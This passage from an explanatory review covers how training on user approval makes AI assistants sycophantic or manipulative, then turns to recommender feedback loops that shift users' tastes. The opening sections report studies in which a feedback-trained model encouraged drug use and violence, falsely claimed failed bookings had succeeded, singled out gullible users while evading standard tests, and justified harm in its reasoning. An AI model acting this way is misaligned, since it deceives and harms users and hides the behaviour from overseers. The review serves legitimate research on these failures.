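Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use, violence and theft in the therapy setting and agreed with extreme political views. When bookings failed, it claimed that they had succeeded, tried to talk users out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. When giving advice, it left out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and users became much more likely to take them. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

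Real people in therapy often value hard truths, so the researchers repeated that experiment but changed it so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions presented these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

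This result is less surprising given that the model can tell users apart. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harm would please 2 users in 100 and displease the other 98, so training would discourage it. A model that can distinguish the two groups can please all 100 by encouraging harm only with the 2 who approve. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that the majority's disapproval would otherwise provide.

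It also makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original. In a version of the experiment with 10 per cent susceptible users, where the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

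The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The 2 per cent result shows a model winning approval from users who were susceptible from the start, in therapy conversations that each ended after one reply. The politics setting shows the same effect. In the booking setting, the model also deceives users, who approve because they falsely believe they have a ticket, but most of them still want what they wanted before.

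Only the advice setting comes close to changing people so that they approve more. There, the model influences what the user does, and the user's experience then raises later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because the simulation guarantees that the harmful action turns out well in the short term. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much. The experiments therefore don't test whether a longer horizon leads a language model to change people more, as the theory predicts for Bob.

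All the users were simulated. The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because their result requires only a small minority of people to give such ratings. That is fair, but the model must also be able to recognise those people from the conversation, and real users, unlike the simulated ones, have no written character descriptions.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

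According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Existing training signals already measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written guidelines and liked by users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

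This is an early assessment from the company responsible, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. Users' approval thus influenced both the training and the choice of which model to release, much as live results influence the engineer in the coin example. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release checks and block releases over such problems even when live comparisons look good.

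The episode shows that approval can reward agreeableness in a deployed product, but not that ChatGPT made anyone easier to please. The update was live for only a few days.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help, as a longer horizon helps with clickbait, because people may come to regret advice that pleased them at first. But long-term satisfaction also depends on who the user has become, so optimising for it could reward a model for changing people so that they end up satisfied.

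### How training amplifies agreement

A model can become more sycophantic during training even if its reward model has only a slight preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training that maximises reward while penalising departures from the original model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(*kr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *k* is how strongly the training favours high reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

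Suppose the original model agrees 20 per cent of the time when a user states a false belief, and every reply that agrees gets 0.5 more reward than every reply that corrects the user. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5*k). Agreement rises from 20 to 40 per cent with *k* = 2, and to 65 per cent with *k* = 4.

Real rewards vary from reply to reply. If A is 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, the general result is

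change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(*kr*)) / E[e^(*kr*)],

where Cov is the covariance and both quantities refer to the original model's replies. When *k* is small, agreement increases if agreeing replies get a higher reward on average. When *k* is large, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough, even if corrections do better on average. Training can't amplify agreement that the original model never shows, so a model that is sure of its facts whatever the user thinks is largely protected.

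Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to bias in the raters' comparisons. In their experiments, such differences were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. Their analysis treats the user's belief as a fixed part of the prompt, so the only effect it describes is the model winning approval.

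### What agreeable assistants do to people

Experiments with human participants show that an agreeable assistant can change people's judgement, at least briefly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. When the community on a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

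The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People whose chatbot agreed with them rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than people whose chatbot disagreed, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, participants read a reply about an imagined conflict. Telling them that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference to these effects.

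People also preferred the agreeable chatbot. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the live conversations rated it 9 per cent higher for quality and 8 to 9 per cent higher for trust. They were also 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward agreement, although the researchers didn't train one.

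The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of agreement and criticism, and the results for a neutral chatbot might have fallen anywhere in between. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the results don't show how long the effects last or whether people go on to apologise less or use the chatbot more.

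These experiments come closer than the others to showing that an assistant changes people so that they approve more. The agreeable chatbot changed people's judgement and got higher ratings, but people may have rated it higher only because they liked hearing that they were right. To test this, researchers could assign people to an agreeable or a neutral assistant for several weeks, then ask both groups to rate the same new answers. If the people who used the agreeable assistant rated agreeable answers higher than the other group did, the assistant would have changed what people approve of.

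Records of ordinary use offer similar but inconclusive evidence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

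In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have been giving feedback. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

Two small groups of conversations show why the timing of a rating matters. In one group of about 50, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had validated, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most still held these beliefs and expressed no regret. In the other group, also about 50, users sent personal messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, and many soon regretted it. Later ratings might reflect regret about the messages, but they would probably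 miss many of the false beliefs, because the users would still hold them.

Sharma and colleagues say that training now often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions, but that human feedback still plays a central role. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On synthetic prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that carried more of these risks.

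## Feedback loops that push tastes to extremes without any incentive

A recommender can push people's tastes a long way just by showing them what they currently like. This only requires that users grow more interested in things as they engage with them; the recommender doesn't need a long horizon or an outer loop. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) derives conditions under which this interest grows without limit.

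One pair of definitions separates a change in the user from a change in what the system shows. An *echo chamber* forms when repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest in an item, and a *filter bubble* forms when the system shows a narrow selection. A filter bubble can form without an echo chamber. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated film viewers who watched whatever the system recommended and gave every film exactly the rating the system had predicted. Nothing in the simulation changed the viewers' tastes, but a measure of how much the recommended films differed from one another fell from 6.75 to 6.30 within ten rounds of retraining.

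### Interest that feeds on clicks

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability

φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)).

This is the *sigmoid function*. It gives a click probability of 0.5 at μ = 0, 0.73 at μ = 1 and 0.27 at μ = −1. A click raises μ by a fixed amount δ (delta), and a pass lowers it by δ. The average change per showing, or *drift*, is therefore

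δφ(μ) − δ(1 − φ(μ)) = δ(2φ(μ) − 1).

With δ = 0.01 and μ = 1, the drift is about 0.0046 per showing. This is small, but it has the same sign as μ and grows as μ moves away from zero. If interest followed the drift exactly, the click probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.91 after 200 showings and pass 0.99 before the 500th. Interest that started at −1 would fall just as fast.

If the system keeps showing an item, a faint initial leaning usually grows into a strong taste in the same direction. Luck matters only for items the user is nearly indifferent to. With δ at 0.01, an item that starts at μ = 0.1, where the user clicks 52.5 per cent of the time, has about an 84 per cent chance of becoming a favourite. At μ = 0.3, the chance is above 99 per cent.

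### The two degeneracy theorems

Jiang and colleagues use *degeneracy* for unbounded movement of a user's interests away from where they started. They measure the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ by squaring the change in interest in each item, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1,

limsup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞,

which means that the distance eventually exceeds any bound, though it may shrink again afterwards. It is *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1,

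lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞,

so that for any bound, the distance eventually exceeds it for good.

The theorems cover a single item that the system shows repeatedly. They hold for any rule that updates interest μ_t by μ_{t+1} = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t), where ξ_t is fresh random noise. F(μ, x) is the probability that the step f is at most x when interest is at μ.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose that F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and that for some level m, F(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ ≥ m and F(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ m. Then interest is weakly degenerate.

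In words, interest must always have some chance of rising when it is above m and some chance of falling when it is below. The proof works for any range from −B to B. Within the range, an outward step of at least some minimum size always has at least a fixed positive probability. A long enough run of such steps leaves the range, and the probability of that run is also above some fixed positive number. Since there are endless chances for such a run, the probability that interest stays in the range forever is zero.

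**Theorem 2.** Suppose also that no step is larger than some constant c, and that for some ε > 0 the average step is above ε when μ is large enough and below −ε when μ is negative enough. Then μ_t goes to +∞ or to −∞ with probability 1.

This proof relies on the drift adding up faster than luck. Far from zero, the drift moves interest outward by at least ε per showing. Luck, the difference between the actual steps and their averages, adds up more slowly than the number of showings, like winnings in a fair game with limited stakes. From far enough out, interest therefore has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, Theorem 1 guarantees that it will leave again, with another better than even chance of leaving for good.

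The click rule with a positive δ meets all these conditions, because its drift approaches δ at one end of the scale and −δ at the other. As interest grows toward infinity, the user's clicks barely change beyond μ = 5, where the click probability is already 0.993. Someone watching only the clicks could not easily tell μ = 5 from μ = 50. Jiang and colleagues show that the theorems also hold on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means approaching one end of the scale.

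### Items that return to indifference

The simulation draws a separate δ for each item, at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Jiang and colleagues write that, by Theorem 2, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but this is wrong for the roughly half of the items whose δ is negative.

When δ is negative, a click lowers interest and a pass raises it, as if the user tired of things after having them. The drift then has the opposite sign to μ and pulls interest back towards zero. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't apply, because it requires an upward drift at high levels of interest.

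Theorem 1 still applies, because a run of unlikely steps can carry interest past any bound. But with δ at −0.01, interest is within 0.1 of zero about two thirds of the time and would take more than 10²⁰ showings, on average, to get from zero to 1. So an item can be weakly degenerate while the user stays indifferent to it for any realistic length of time.

The mistake has little effect on the main simulation results, because the systems that favour liked or clicked items soon settle on items with a positive δ. It matters more for the claim that even random recommendations cause degeneracy, which holds for only about half the catalogue. The paper's formula for the long-run speed under random choice includes every item. Leaving out those with a negative δ lowers the result by about 30 per cent.

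### How fast five recommenders change the user

The main simulation had 100 items, with initial interests drawn at random between −1 and 1. At each of 5,000 steps, the system showed five items, and the user clicked or passed on each one separately. Jiang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs. They measured speed as the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ divided by the number of steps. From fastest to slowest, the recommenders were:

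| Recommender | How it chooses five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Highest δ |
| Oracle | Highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Highest click rate in a random draw from its current estimates |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Highest estimated click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items, with new items first |
| Random | No preference |

The optimal oracle was the fastest by far. Every recommender except the random one quickly narrowed both the items it showed and the items the user liked most to about five.

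The ordinary oracle knows the user perfectly and shows whatever the user likes best right now. Like the myopic learner in the two-topic example, it never gives up a click to change anyone. Yet in this model it shifts the user's tastes further than the less accurate bandit algorithms do. The random recommender, which doesn't try to raise any score, also shifts them, but much more slowly.

Jiang and colleagues say that the optimal oracle maximises long-run engagement as well as speed. The engagement claim can't be right either, because the oracle picks items by how strongly they respond to feedback, and users dislike about half of those items from the start. It keeps showing them even as the dislike deepens and users click on them less and less.

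### Exploration and new items as brakes

A little exploration can speed up changes in a user's interests rather than slow them. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the oracle's ranking and ran it for 20,000 steps. Without noise, the oracle tends to stay with the items the user liked most at the start, and the user's interest in some of these responds only weakly to clicks. With a small amount of noise, the oracle found items with a higher δ, which rose to the top and stayed there, so interests changed faster. As the noise increased further, the speed fell steadily.

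A larger catalogue sped up both oracles by giving them more fast-changing items to choose from, but it slowed down random choice and the two bandit algorithms because they spread their showings over more items. UCB slowed the most because it has to try every new item before repeating any. It speeds up again afterwards.

Continually adding items is a more lasting way to slow the drift. If a platform shows five items per step and also adds five, it could in principle show each item only once. If the catalogue grows more slowly than linearly with time, the platform must show some items more and more times, without limit. Jiang and colleagues tested catalogues of 100 + 5t^η items at step t, for three values of η (eta). The table gives the calculated effect of random choice over 10,000 steps on an item that was there from the start, assuming that interest followed the drift, with δ = 0.01 and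 μ = 1.

| Growth of the catalogue | Final size | Expected showings of the item | Final interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0) | 100 | 500 | 5.1 |
| Slowing (η = 0.5) | 600 | 128 | 1.7 |
| Steady (η = 1) | 50,100 | 6 | 1.03 |

In the simulation, random choice and UCB appeared to stop the degeneracy when the pool of items grew at a slowing rate, while Thompson sampling needed steady growth. The two oracles caused degeneracy at every growth rate because they kept choosing the same items. Random choice with slowing growth would not stop the degeneracy over a longer run, though. The expected number of times an item is shown keeps rising, roughly with the square root of time, so the user's interest in it would keep climbing.

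Whether new items help depends on what counts as an item. Jiang and colleagues let an item stand for a whole category, such as a type of news, and assume that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in any other. A video site gets new videos all the time, but far fewer new genres. If watching one war film makes someone keener on war films in general, adding more of them won't slow the feedback loop.

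### Amplification when items share features

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, make the similar objection that real recommenders largely infer how a user will react to an item from their reactions to similar ones. Their own model uses *matrix factorisation*, which describes each item by a short list of features, x, and each user by a matching list of estimated tastes, u. An item's score, s, is the sum of the products of matching entries in x and u, and the system's predicted probability that the user will like the item is φ(s). The system recommends items at random with probabilities proportional to e^(βs), so a larger β concentrates recommendations on the highest-scoring items.

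The user's reaction is always a little stronger than the system predicts. For an item with a positive score, the true probability of liking it is

φ(s) + c(1 − φ(s)) · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33s·e^(−s²).

Here c, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is influenced. The function r is largest for moderate scores, on the reasoning that people with firm opinions have little room to move. For items with negative scores, the effect is reversed, so the user likes them less than predicted.

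Suppose c is 0.5 and an item's score is 0.5. The system predicts a 62 per cent chance of a like, but the true chance is 79 per cent. The system raises the score only to correct this error, but the user's taste strengthens with each correction, so the prediction remains too low. By the time the score reaches 1, the prediction is 73 per cent and the true chance is 85 per cent.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the process has only one resting point, u = 0 (a user with no leanings at all), if the items' features have *full rank*, meaning that between them the items vary in every direction the model can represent. From anywhere else, the average update makes u longer at every step, because it multiplies u by a matrix whose eigenvalues (stretching factors) are all above 1. The proof doesn't establish how fast u grows, and the length of u could keep increasing but still level off if the system's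 updates keep shrinking.

They also state that if the features are uncorrelated, the score of every item moves away from zero at every step. This is false for some catalogues. One counterexample has three items in two dimensions, pointing 120 degrees apart and scaled to meet the condition, and a user vector of length 1.22 that points 40 degrees from the first item towards the second. With β = 2, c = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the first item gets about three quarters of the recommendations. These pull the user's tastes towards the first item and away from the second, whose score falls from 0.17 to 0.15. So a user's tastes can be amplified as a whole without each of them being amplified. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the average predicted chance of a like still moved towards 1 for liked items and towards 0 for the rest.

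In a simulated catalogue of 100,000 items, a small share represented objectionable material. For users whose tastes leaned towards it, this material made up a growing share of recommendations, even when it was only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue. The recommendations moved towards it through ordinary items with similar features.

Slower updates to the system's estimates reduced the amplification. This follows partly from how the model defines the user's true preferences, which depend on those estimates and so change more slowly when the estimates do. Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender with people who had been seeing a lot of borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. They saw less of it than a control group of the same size, and their likes, comments and other interactions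 rose by up to 2 per cent. The result suggests the system had been showing these people more of this content than suited them, but the experiment didn't measure whether their tastes had changed.

### Tastes that turn towards what the system shows

A taste can also change direction without getting any stronger. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent the user's tastes and each item by arrows of length 1, called p and q. The user's *affinity* for an item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. After the system shows item q, the user's tastes become

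p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η is now the user's sensitivity. If the user likes the item, p turns towards it, and if the user dislikes it, p turns away.

With p = (0.6, 0.8), q = (1, 0) and η = 0.5, the affinity is 0.6. The first showing adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first entry of p, giving (0.9, 0.8). This rescales to (0.747, 0.664), so the affinity is now 0.747. The second showing gives (1.121, 0.664), which rescales to (0.860, 0.510). Two showings have raised the affinity from 0.60 to 0.86.

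In general, after t showings of the same item,

1/(p_t·q)² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × [1/(p_0·q)² − 1].

(The exponent is −t in the paper's proposition but −2t in its proof, and −2t also matches the example.) The right-hand side shrinks quickly. At this sensitivity, a user who starts with an affinity of 0.1 passes 0.95 after nine showings, and one who starts at −0.1 comes to dislike the item just as strongly.

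A recommender can therefore do well with very little information about its users. If it forever shows one item that the user likes even slightly, the total affinity it loses compared with a perfect recommender stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. It can find such an item by briefly trying two contrasting ones. Even a nearly perfect score is thus no evidence that the system has learned what the user originally wanted.

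Dean and Morgenstern point out that personalisation changes the outcome for the population. If everyone sees the same item, people split into those who love it and those who hate it. If each user keeps seeing the item closest to their own tastes, people gather around many different items and lose the finer differences between them, which the paper calls *mode collapse*. (Whether recommenders also make different people's behaviour alike is a separate question.)

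The paper also covers how to recommend items without changing the user's tastes, and scores a system by how closely those tastes still match the original p_0. Always showing the closest item fails because the user's tastes settle on that item. A random mix can work. If there are items 30 degrees to either side of the user's tastes, showing only one would eventually turn those tastes by 30 degrees, but showing each half the time makes the two pulls cancel out on average.

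For larger catalogues, the designer chooses a probability α_i for each item q_i so that p_0 is the leading eigenvector of Σ α_i q_i q_iᵀ, the direction in which the mix pulls most strongly. This is possible only if, after reversing any items the user dislikes, some positively weighted combination of the items points along p_0 without giving any item too much weight. Dean and Morgenstern express the search for these probabilities as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. With a suitable mix, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of time, rather than in proportion to time as it does when the designer always shows the closest item.

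The guarantee assumes that people become less impressionable as they see more items. If their sensitivity stays constant, their tastes keep fluctuating. The system also needs as input the user's tastes from before it began to influence them. In principle, it can calculate these from ratings of a varied enough set of items, since the model specifies how each item shown changed the user. But the paper does not resolve how to do this when the ratings are noisy.

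### Boredom, baselines and creators

All of these results depend on the assumption that engaging with something makes people like it more. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, find unlimited interest in one kind of content implausible. They propose models based on three effects known from psychology, under which preferences always stay within bounds:

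- *Mere exposure.* People come to like what they see often, so tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown.
- *Operant conditioning.* People want more of what turned out better than they expected and less of what disappointed them.
- *Hedonic adaptation.* Tastes drift back to a personal baseline, whatever the system shows.

Bounded change can still be large. Under mere exposure, a system that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating draws the user's tastes all the way to that item. Under operant conditioning, the user cycles between enthusiasm and boredom. As the system repeats a favourite, the user's expectations rise, the item starts to disappoint, and interest collapses until something else takes its place. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature they reviewed, and they didn't test any of the models on data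 from a real recommender.

If people tire of repetition and recover after a break, a system scored on engagement can do better by varying what it shows. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) proves that when all items are equally rewarding and people tire of them in the same predictable way, the best policy is to rotate through them. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) used language models to simulate users. A filter bubble still formed, but it ended up weaker within finer categories of video than at the broadest level. The paper suggests boredom as the reason for this difference.

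A pull towards a baseline limits the change without necessarily making it small. In the model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, each new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion (weight a), current opinion (weight b) and the recommended content. A user who always clicks on the same content ends up at

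w × original opinion + (1 − w) × content, with w = a/(1 − b).

Suppose someone starts at −1, firmly against a proposal, and sees only content at +1. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, w is 0.375 and the person ends up at 0.25, mildly in favour. Users in this model can also protect themselves by clicking less. Those who steadily reduce their clicking return to their original opinion, and those who cut back only when they notice a shift can keep it within a limit they choose.

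Adding random content often moderates opinions less than one might hope, and it can lower engagement. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) use a model in which opinions range from 0 to 1 and move part of the way towards each recommended item. A system that shows only 1s to users above 0.5 and only 0s to everyone else drives opinions to the two ends. If a fifth of the content is random instead, opinions no longer reach the ends, but those of users who stay on their side of the midpoint settle around 0.9 or 0.1, the average recommendation they receive. More random content brings opinions closer together but lowers engagement, which in this model depends on agreement with the content. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that people also differ in how much unfamiliar content they can take before their experience gets worse, which would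 limit how much random content a platform can show.

When creators adapt to their audiences, random exploration can drive polarization instead of slowing it. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models users who move towards creators they like and creators who adapt to the audience the system sends them. It proves that if every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, as random exploration ensures, and neither side changes too fast, everyone eventually ends up in one cluster or in two opposite ones. By contrast, a system that recommends only each user's *k* most relevant creators can sustain as many clusters as the number of creators divided by *k*, which is 20 clusters for 100 creators and a *k* of 5.

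The theorem gives no time scale. Its proof, like that of weak degeneracy, relies on an unlikely run of recommendations that must eventually occur, but this could take an extremely long time. The experiments therefore give better evidence that the effect could happen within a realistic period. In simulations on artificial data and film ratings, Lin and colleagues found that methods meant to increase diversity made polarisation more likely, while a stricter focus on relevance preserved more variety.

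## Recommenders that make users' behaviour alike

A recommender can make people behave more alike even if nobody's tastes change. This can happen when developers retrain it on choices that its earlier recommendations influenced, as if those choices showed only what people like. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls this problem *algorithmic confounding*. A confounder is a factor that distorts the apparent relation between two things by influencing both. Here the confounder is the user's taste, which affects both what the system recommends, through past choices, and what the user chooses now.

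Suppose Ann's favourite film is a western and Ben's is a musical. Each would get a utility (a measure of benefit) of 0.6 from their favourite and 0.4 from a current hit. The system lists the hit first and the favourite second for each of them. People tend to choose from the top of a list, so suppose second place reduces a film's appeal to 57 per cent of what it would be in first place. The favourite's appeal falls to 0.34, below the hit's 0.4, so Ann and Ben both choose the hit. The next training run therefore includes two more choices of the hit and none of the western or the musical, which helps keep the hit at the top of other people's lists.

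### A simulation with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, each of whom gets a fixed utility V from each item, depending on how well the item matches their tastes. This utility has two parts:

V = P + Q,

where P is the part the user knows about before choosing and Q is the part they discover only afterwards. The recommender knows neither. At every step, each user picks one item they haven't had before, namely the one with the highest value of

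P × n^(−0.8),

where n is the item's position in their list. For second place the multiplier is 0.57, as in the example. An item in tenth place needs more than six times the known utility of the first item to beat it.

On average, P makes up 98 per cent of V, and this share hardly varies. The users would therefore choose almost perfectly if every item were equally easy to find. So the simulation mainly measures how far ranking diverts people from what they already know they want. It provides little evidence about how well recommenders introduce people to unfamiliar things, which is much of their value in practice.

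The six recommenders rank items in different ways:

- *Popularity* puts the most-chosen items first, in the same order for everyone.
- *Content filtering* matches items' attributes to the tastes it infers from a user's past choices.
- *Matrix factorisation* infers both tastes and attributes from everyone's choices.
- *Social filtering* favours what a user's contacts chose. In the simulation, contacts tend to have similar tastes.
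- *Random* puts items in random order.
- *Ideal* ranks items by their true utility to each user.

Chaney and colleagues average their results over 10 random seeds. They state that each run lasts 1,000 intervals, with 10 new items per interval, but the two training schedules they describe and use for their results last only 100 intervals. In the first, users see the newest items in random order for 50 intervals, then the system trains once and makes recommendations for another 50. In the second, the system starts training after 10 intervals and retrains at each of the remaining 90 on all the data so far. The 1,000 may be the number of items, since 100 intervals with 10 new items each produce 1,000 items.

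### Measuring how alike two users are

The *Jaccard index* of two users is the number of items they have both chosen, divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index is 0 if two users have chosen no items in common and 1 if they have chosen exactly the same items. If each has watched five films and two of those are the same, they have watched eight different films between them, so the index is 2/8 = 0.25. With three films in common, it would be 3/7, or about 0.43.

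People with similar tastes should have some choices in common, so a high index doesn't by itself show a fault in the recommender. Chaney and colleagues therefore subtract the index that the same two users would have under the ideal system. If the pair above would share two films under ideal recommendations but actually share three, the excess is 0.18. *Homogenization* here means this excess, the degree to which users' consumption is more alike than their tastes alone would make it.

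They pair users in two ways. One pairs each user with the person whom the recommender represents as most similar, which shows whether people are converging on their nearest neighbours. The other pairs users at random, which shows whether the whole population is converging. (The popularity system represents everyone identically, so its "nearest" neighbours are arbitrary.)

### Training once and retraining at every step

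When the system trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but this difference then faded. A likely reason is that the system kept recommending only items from before its training. Since nobody could choose an item twice, users worked through its top recommendations and moved on to newer items, which they came across at random.

With retraining at every step, every system except the random one made neighbours more alike than the ideal system did. The excess kept growing with more training, without a matching gain in utility. The same systems also made randomly paired users more alike. This effect was largest for popularity ranking, smaller and about equal for matrix factorisation and social filtering, and smallest for content filtering.

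Users who got less utility relative to what the ideal system would have given them tended to be more homogenized. Chaney and colleagues conclude that homogenization harms these users by steering them towards worse choices. The Ann and Ben example shows how that could happen, but the correlation could also arise if the system models some users' unusual tastes badly, since it may then both recommend the wrong things to them and treat them too much like their neighbours.

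Homogenization is also different from concentration, in which a few items get most of the choices. Chaney and colleagues measure concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when people choose all items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all the choices. Suppose four users, in two pairs of neighbours, each choose two items from a catalogue of four. If one pair both choose items 1 and 2 and the other pair both choose 3 and 4, neighbours are identical but the Gini coefficient is 0. If all four users choose items 1 and 2, neighbours are just as similar, but the Gini coefficient is 0.5. In the simulation, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation concentrated their choices on fewer items.

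### What the replication reproduced

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation with their own software package for studying recommenders. They assumed each run lasted 100 steps and averaged 400 trials instead of 10. They found the same overall pattern. Retraining made neighbours much more alike than training once did, and the random system produced about as much similarity as the ideal one. After a single training, similarity under most of the systems rose at first, then fell or grew more slowly.

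Their curves did not match the originals exactly. They worked from the published description without the original code and used a different version of matrix factorisation. They also had to guess some details, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance. They tried many interpretations of the description and kept the one whose results were closest to the original, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than if they had fixed every detail in advance. They report only the comparison between neighbours, so the replication doesn't test the findings about random pairs, lost utility or concentration.

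Lucherini and colleagues also extended the simulation to include creators who make more of whatever users have just chosen. Individual creators narrowed their range under all six recommenders, even the random one. The Jaccard index can miss the effect of this on users. If Ann watches only one creator and Ben only another, and the two creators start making similar videos, Ann and Ben consume more similar content but their index stays at 0. The researchers therefore measured the distance between the average items that two users had consumed. They report that this distance grew and conclude that users became more alike, although a larger distance should mean that they became less alike.

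### Reweighting the data

One remedy is to correct the training data for how often the system showed each item. Suppose it showed film A to 80 users out of 100 and film B to the other 20, and half of each group watched the film they were shown. The raw counts are 40 for A and 10 for B, so A looks four times as popular. Dividing each count by the share of users who were shown the film gives 40/0.8 = 50 for A and 10/0.2 = 50 for B.

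In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could both raise utility and reduce homogenization. They left a full study for later. The method needs a record of what each user saw, or at least of how likely the system was to show it, so they advise platforms to log which recommender was running as well as what people did. Weighting also can't recover information that nobody collected, such as reactions to a film that no one saw. If only two people saw a film, their reactions get a very large weight.

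The same bias affects tests on past data. A recommender tends to do well if it resembles the one in use when the data were collected, because the users chose from lists like its own. The widely used MovieLens film ratings come from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which infers a user's tastes from other people's behaviour. Chaney and colleagues expect collaborative filtering methods to look better on these data than they are.

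### Results that depend on the recommender and the catalogue

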